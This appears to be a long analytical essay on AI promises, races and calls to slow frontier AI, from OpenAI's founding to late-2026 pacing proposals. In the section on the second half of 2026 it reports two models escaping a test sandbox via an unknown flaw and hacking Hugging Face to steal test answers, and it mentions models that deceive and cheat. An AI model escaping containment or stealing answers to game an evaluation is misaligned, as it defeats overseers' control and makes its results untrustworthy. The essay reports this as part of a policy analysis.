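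Penicillin had a slow start even without a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. The need was great, since bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Part of the delay was technical, because penicillin was very hard to purify, but eleven years is a long time for so few people to try. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

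Other entries on her list are less convincing as examples of restraint. Nuclear power slowed because of falling demand and high interest rates as well as safety rules. Grace also says that nuclear and biological weapons may not be very useful. Maas's much longer catalogue has the same problem, because it includes technologies that people delayed or abandoned for many different reasons.

Neither list can show how often people hold back a valuable technology, but this doesn't matter much for Grace's main purpose, which is to answer people who say that slowing a technology is unheard of. A handful of good cases is enough to refute them, but not to show that slowing AI is likely to work.

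Hindsight creates another difficulty. Brown and Michael note that people tend to revise their memories of past expectations to fit what happened. Supersonic airliners already look to many people like a technology that nobody really wanted, and mirror bacteria may one day look the same. The best protection is to rely on documents from the time, such as budgets, private notes and records of votes.

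### Whether most technologies are races

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander questions whether technology races usually have anything to win. His examples are electricity, cars and computers. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but the overall balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has all three technologies. He thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not, whereas a country two years behind in most technologies has a slightly worse version.

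In the essay, written before GPT-5's release, Alexander made one exception for AI. If an AI could improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight, being first would matter a great deal. But nobody would have time to correct the AI's mistakes, so safety would matter even more. He accuses many advocates of racing of wanting to "have it both ways" by calling AI an ordinary technology when someone raises safety and a contest for world power when someone proposes a delay.

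This is a good test of consistency, but AI could fall between his two cases. It might advance quickly enough for a lead to bring lasting military or commercial power without becoming uncontrollable overnight. His examples also cover countries over many decades, while companies and governments work on shorter timescales. General Electric and Westinghouse had plenty to gain from winning the reactor market, even though doing so did not make the winner a world power.

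Alexander chose his examples, as Grace did, but the choice matters more in his case because his claim is about most technologies. Someone else could list gunpowder, ocean-going ships and machine guns, which gave some countries great power over others for a long time. Alexander's examples show at most that a technology can transform the world without giving a lasting advantage to whoever had it first, but that is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes there will be such an advantage.

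### What atomic history can teach about AI

Researchers looking for lessons for AI have drawn on the history of nuclear technology more than that of any other technology. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies do much of the work on AI, software is harder to detect than a uranium plant, and experts disagree more about the danger of AI than about that of nuclear weapons.

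These differences are a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy an institution. An inspector can measure uranium, but the equivalent for an AI model is not obvious, so several proposals concentrate on advanced computer chips. One, "Chips for Peace", borrows from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Under this proposal, countries that regulate their most powerful AI would share its benefits widely and together restrict supplies to countries that stay outside.

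Hatz replies to the critics that much of this research does not depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear technology. Nuclear history has given researchers a vocabulary for describing rivalry and deterrence, and evidence that governments can seriously discuss plans as radical as international ownership of uranium. Toby Ord, one of the writers in the review, also draws a warning from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite its strict security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they succeed, because rivals would learn the key ideas and be close behind.

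An analogy can even be useful because it fails. If researchers find that a nuclear agreement worked only because inspectors could count missiles, they learn that an AI agreement would need a substitute for that count. The danger is in drawing every lesson from a single analogy. Someone who thinks only of the atomic bomb will expect a race with one winner, while electricity alone would lead them to expect none. Hatz mentions work on the space race that stresses prestige, which neither comparison would bring to mind.

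Comparing several technologies reduces this danger, but the differences between them remain. Researchers can more modestly ask whether the same mechanism appears in cases that otherwise have little in common. For example, negotiators struggled to separate civilian from military work with airliners in 1932 and with nuclear explosives in 1958, although the machines, governments and experts were quite different. This makes it more likely that AI negotiators will have the same trouble, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they will overcome it.

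## Promises and the AI race, 2014 to mid-2026

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, did not trust Google with it. Fortune (2026) reports that in testimony in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Larry Page, a Google co-founder, who had called him a "specieist". Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission, so this account suited his case.

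Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces better evidence from the time, an email that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn what they might at a start-up.

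Altman and Musk became OpenAI's co-chairs that December. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and to share any patents. The statement did not mention Google, although Altman had argued privately from what that rival stood to gain. His private argument and the public promise are consistent if Google would have been careless with AI or kept its benefits to itself, but Altman offered no evidence in the email that it would have done either.

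The promise also created another competitor, OpenAI. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and pledged to stop competing and start helping if a careful rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But it also said it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Several of its researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021 on similar reasoning, and Musk set up xAI in 2023. Each group could believe it was making the race safer by joining, although in the model by Armstrong and colleagues every additional team raises the risk.

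OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the pledge to help a rival, along with a cap on investors' returns. The company dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Altman (2026) did not repeat the pledge in *Our principles*, though he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other laboratories on safety "before proceeding further".

### The pause letter and its critics

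In February 2023 Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "the race starts today", meaning the race with Google for the search business. Six weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

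The letter contained its own promise, a "long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had. It listed human cloning and gain-of-function research, among others, as evidence that society could pause a technology. Gain-of-function research was an awkward example because the flu researchers had resumed their work after a year.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Musk signed the letter about two weeks after incorporating xAI. Critics made the two usual arguments, about benefits and about rivals. The computer scientist Andrew Ng pointed to new uses in education, health care and food, and said improving on GPT-4 would help many people. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said a pause would "simply benefit China".

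Ng's objection rested partly on a misunderstanding of how much the pause would cover. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using existing commercial systems. A hospital could have kept using GPT-4, and a university could have kept predicting the shapes of proteins. The objection has since become stronger because scientists and doctors increasingly use the same general models that the pause was meant to hold back.

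The investor Marc Andreessen took the argument against delay furthest. In the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing a life-saving AI was "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously trying to slow AI in medicine, and whether Andreessen had considered the lives that AI might end. The second question is harder for him to answer, because by his reasoning haste also kills the people a safer system would have spared, and he did not count those deaths.

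He also drew on atomic history. In a passage that benedante (2023) quotes, he wrote that people had invented the precautionary principle to keep nuclear power stations from spreading, and called this perhaps "the most catastrophic mistake in Western society" of his lifetime. The deaths from coal smoke give him part of a case. But American orders for reactors collapsed mostly because demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive. The economist Quiggin (2023) added that Andreessen had overlooked the best recent example for techno-optimists, solar power. The world was adding about 400 gigawatts of it a year, nearly as much as the capacity of all existing reactors. (A solar panel produces perhaps a fifth as much electricity over a year as a reactor of the same rated power, so this flatters solar somewhat.)

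According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer listened to Andreessen, who was due at Schumer's forum on AI the following week. In May 2024 Schumer's group recommended spending $32 billion a year on non-military AI research, but Congress did not pass a law to do it.

Andreessen's own experience suggests that arguments about China worked better in Washington. Mollman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* that those conversations changed when he brought up China. Japan had served the same purpose in Congress during the Fifth Generation project. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen had called for Western dominance in AI, writing "We win, they lose" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

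### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had avoided writing much about AI's benefits, partly because a company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist. But in October 2024 he made unusually detailed predictions in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such AI might arrive as early as 2026, and predicted that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

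Amodei reasoned that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often long after they first become possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Amodei concluded that the main constraint was a shortage of talent, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He did not expect a hundredfold increase, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

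Amodei's argument is weakest where it infers from the rarity of discoveries that talent is scarce. He mentions that good ideas, including mRNA vaccines, often waited years because other scientists would not support them. More ideas would not necessarily solve that problem, although an AI that could run the experiments itself might need less support.

Some of his predictions also go beyond the trends he cites for them. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and suggests that AI could reduce them by 95% or more. At 2% a year, a full century leaves

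0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

of today's rate, and a 95% reduction takes about 148 years. A compressed century would therefore have to contain faster progress than the last few decades did. He also expects human lifespan to double to 150, which he calls "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. That earlier gain came mostly from saving children, as he acknowledges, while the next one would require slowing old age. The case for haste depends heavily on this prediction.

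Amodei was less confident about poverty. He described economic growth of 20% a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario" that would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, ten years of such growth gives

2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $12,400,

which is close to China's level, but five years gives only about $5,000. If the population meanwhile grows by 2.5% a year, the ten-year figure falls to about $9,700.

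He then tied these benefits to rivalry. He proposed that a coalition of democracies should develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He compared this plan to Atoms for Peace, which it closely resembles. Under the plan, a cancer drug that could help patients everywhere would also be an incentive for governments to support the coalition.

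Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar but less political medical promise. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". Yet he told the Guardian that August that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold, so by his account the race to sell chatbots was not the best route to cures.

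Altman revived a famous phrase of the atomic age in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025: "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." He expected the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity, and said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, one kilowatt-hour, which costs most American households less than 20 cents, covers about 2,900 queries. The comparison leaves out the capital cost of chips and buildings, and capital also turned out to be the main cost of nuclear power.

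Altman's essay said developers should first solve the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman's essay calls the takeoff gentle, which gives few readers a reason to ask what happens if developers fail to make AI reliable.

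### From safety to opportunity

Britain hosted the first international meeting of governments on advanced AI, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates in Paris that he had come not to discuss safety but "to talk about AI opportunity". He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Willard Libby had said almost exactly the same about reactors in 1955. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

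In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) regretted that "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions". He was well placed to notice this change, though he also wanted more attention to risk.

American policy had already changed in January 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed a new order whose stated aim was to strengthen American dominance in AI "to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". He thus gave human flourishing, a benefit that everyone might share, as a reason for one country to lead.

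The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed on 23 July 2025. It promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and on the same day Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres. But the plan also told officials to test leading models for national security risks and to require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their customers.

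In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission to apply AI to science, calling it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy hoped to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Trump's order gave the department 270 days to show that a shared system of government supercomputers, data and AI models could work on at least one scientific problem, but did not itself provide any new money.

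China's government makes its promise in more cooperative language. In its July 2025 plan for governing AI worldwide, it says that AI can be an "international public good that benefits humanity". At home it has long treated AI as a contest. In 2017 it planned to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. The 2025 target is for use, so China could meet it without overtaking the best American model.

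At the Paris summit Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the AI race was far from over and that Europe wanted AI to be "a force for good and for growth". She announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. That week the Commission also decided to withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. It said that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on the law, which may well have been true. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk AI systems, due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027. Technical standards were behind schedule, so companies would have had trouble complying on time anyway.

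### Studies of manifestos and strategies

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for common patterns in Andreessen's manifesto and two other texts. One was a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments stop it. The other was the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms such as surveillance and bias. They asked what future each text described, who would win and lose, what part science played, and how much choice people had.

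They found that all three treated the future as more or less fixed unless people adopted the author's own solution. This describes Andreessen fairly, since he left little room for a useful regulator. It is less convincing as a criticism of the other two, because a warning that things will end badly unless we act may be right, as when a doctor warns a patient about high blood pressure.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also summarise two larger studies. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022) read policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argued that such plans lock governments in, because governments then have to earn a return on the money they spent and make their public promises come true. This is van Lente's account of how promises become requirements, applied to whole countries. Onur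 Bakiner (2023) studied 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found much less agreement. Companies, campaigners and others each described the problem differently.

None of these studies can show that a promise changed a policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one prominent text for each group, call the result a snapshot, and say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. Bareis and Katzenbach studied four countries that had all decided to back AI, so they had no comparison with a country that heard the same promises and did not back it. To learn more, researchers would need interviews with officials, or private papers like those historians have for Eisenhower.

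Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that American laboratories first promised to benefit all of humanity and then, over about two years, began to describe a contest with China that only one side could win. She thinks they did so partly because competition with China was almost the only argument that could still win both parties' support for government funding. She also warns that if Chinese leaders believe this message, they will speed up too.

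Her account of the timing fits the public statements better than the private ones. Altman's email shows he was thinking about a rival before OpenAI existed. In September 2017 two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they feared Hassabis might create. By 2024 the rival was China rather than Google, and competition with China, unlike competition with Google, could help OpenAI get federal support for power stations and data centres.

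### Profit, fear and the promise

Most of the money behind the race is private. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year, largely on data centres. Altman attributes OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, made while its revenue is still relatively small, to a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". That may be sincere, but a company that expected to dominate an enormous market would also buy computing power ahead of revenue.

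The sums that investors put into different kinds of AI help separate the two motives. On 31 March 2025 Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Hassabis founded, announced it had raised $600 million. The same day OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion, about 67 times as much. If the hope of curing disease had been the main attraction, the gap would probably have been smaller. Amodei would answer that a general AI will do a biologist's work along with everything else, so investing in general AI also funds medicine. But investors could expect returns from programming and office work much sooner than from medicine.

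Investors also changed how OpenAI kept its promise. SoftBank, which led the $40 billion round, could have cut its contribution sharply if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025, and OpenAI restructured that October. In their 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman had already admitted letting "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, even though OpenAI was then a non-profit with no shareholders.

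Military fear explains some decisions that the promise of AI's benefits cannot. In October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the American government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to slow down its armed forces. People could support that policy without believing in AI's promised benefits. But fear of China has not always prevailed. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than before, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The deal suggests that his administration cared about more than winning the race.

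The promise seems to have mattered most when politicians decided on rules. In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them if they didn't. His main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He also feared "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen's investment firm had all opposed the bill, so lobbying could explain the veto instead, but their lobbyists were making the same argument about innovation.

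A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois passed similar laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, arguing that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The same promises led to different rules depending on who was deciding, and state legislators evidently chose to regulate despite them.

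The federal government's behaviour in 2026 is stronger counter-evidence. In the spring an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed that advanced AI could be a serious threat to computer security. In June Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this amounted to licensing in practice. The promised benefits were as large as ever, and the administration still talked about winning, but officials changed their minds about how fast companies should release new models because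 they could see a danger for themselves.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went further, asking for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block their release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic had backed the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It might gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, but its own models would face the same tests.

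He still argued that delay does harm, but he applied the argument to drug regulation, where testing and approving a new medicine typically takes seven to eight years. He suggested that regulators prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal experiments and trials. This avoids a confusion in Andreessen's manifesto, because if trials are what slow medicines down, speeding them up saves lives without anyone having to build a more dangerous AI sooner.

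### Benefits that have arrived

Some of the benefits are real, so the promises are not just advertising. Millions of researchers have used AlphaFold's predictions. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, whose final results appeared in the Lancet in January 2026, compared ordinary breast screening with screening in which AI helped to read the scans. Before the next appointment, doctors found 1.55 missed cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but AI-supported screening was at least no worse, and an earlier report from the trial found that it reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

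Drugs are taking longer. In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups and was designed mainly to test safety.

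Neither of these medical systems depended much on the race to build the most powerful general model. ScreenPoint Medical, a specialist Dutch company, made the one that read the Swedish scans. A Kenyan study better supports the large laboratories' case. In 2025 OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. The study did not find a clear difference in how patients fared, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result.

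Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), explain why even a good AI system may change the world slowly. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in fields like medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

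If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, both arguments for haste become weaker. If hospitals need years to adopt a new model, a laboratory that releases it six months late delays the benefits to patients by less than six months, and a country that is six months behind loses little. Still, they would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse and accidents than pause development, and they think that restricting who can build powerful models would concentrate power in a few hands.

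Programming is a difficult case for them because, according to Amodei, AI went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies in about four years. Software companies can adopt a new tool in an afternoon and test its work automatically, which a clinic cannot do. In Kenya, the model had been on sale for months before the study began, but Penda still had to fit the assistant into its clinicians' routine and coach them to act on its warnings.

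## The calls to slow AI in the second half of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* how the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face caught the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

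On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures by the next day. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The statement, which the blogger Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

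The employees did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In 1974 the biologists stopped first and worked out the rules during their moratorium, whereas the AI employees kept working and wanted the tools in place before any slowdown. Their reason was competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief that AI might soon need a slowdown, but that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

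The signatories were a small minority of the industry. A count quoted by Mowshowitz puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. The signatories also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than panic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to another company, wanted the laboratories to design the tools themselves before the government stepped in.

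### Amodei's September essay

In a letter on 4 September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). A few days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

On 12 September, Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face breach had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet.

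His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, particularly China.

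Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on other people.

Amodei had not supported the 2023 call for a pause, and still thought it had made little sense at the time. He argued that researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the models of 2023, just as a psychologist could learn little about people from bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had dangerous behavior to study. His argument is close to Bostrom's advice to delay late rather than early. It is fair as a point about research on the models themselves, but a pause in 2023 could also have been used for other work, such as drafting laws or designing ways to verify an agreement.

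The response was quick. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), and Altman told his employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

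David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) summarises his question in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. One possible reason is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Another is that competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. A company could still slow down a little by itself.

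Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his business. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would stay independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, he argued, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He noted that bank supervisors also work inside banks, but they have legal authority.

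### An accord and a ban

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". On 29 September, however, Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) noted that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

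The accord became more definite in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor may find problems that delay a model, but the commitments themselves do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

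Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objected in November that this provision would criminalize some of today's AI. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

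### The proposals of 30 November

Two more proposals appeared on the same day at the end of November. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the dangers each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models too.
- **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier companies would have to admit them.
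- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models.
- **Pacing.** Companies could not go beyond certain levels of capability until their safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei had already wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. This outline would also let the government block training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

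Anthropic also made some changes without waiting for a law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models.

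Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they argued humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

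An agreement like this needs a way to measure a model's intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a perplexity limit would be good but less good than other ways of pacing, partly because companies could cheat. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look less intelligent than it was. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also thought the measure was easy to game, and that it missed much of what makes models capable.

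### How much delay the measures would cause

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, put the same delay into their model of AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, reports that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

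Both could be right. A six-week pause may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead, but it would hardly delay dangerous AI, because other companies would carry on and Anthropic's own researchers would keep finding better methods while the computers are idle.

The waiting periods have more effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, while Lifland looked at two earlier milestones. All these figures are very uncertain and assume that a company applies the wait to each new model.

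| Wait before each new model helps with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

A 60-day wait can cause more than 60 days of delay in total because each generation of models has to wait in turn. But each generation adds much less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

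In September Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year (126 days), much less than he said he wanted, but it could still be worthwhile. If a year's delay breaks even by lowering the chance of AI killing everyone by about 0.7 percentage points, a 126-day delay would need to lower it by only about a quarter of a point.

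Some critics thought the whole approach was too timid. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed to 85. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

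### The charge of regulatory capture

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) carried the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" Sacks, however, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). In August he had said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

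The charge seems reasonable. Smaller rivals would struggle to meet the rules, and a speed limit might help the leader stay ahead. Karpf, whose politics are very different from Sacks's, also thought all the proposals benefited Anthropic.

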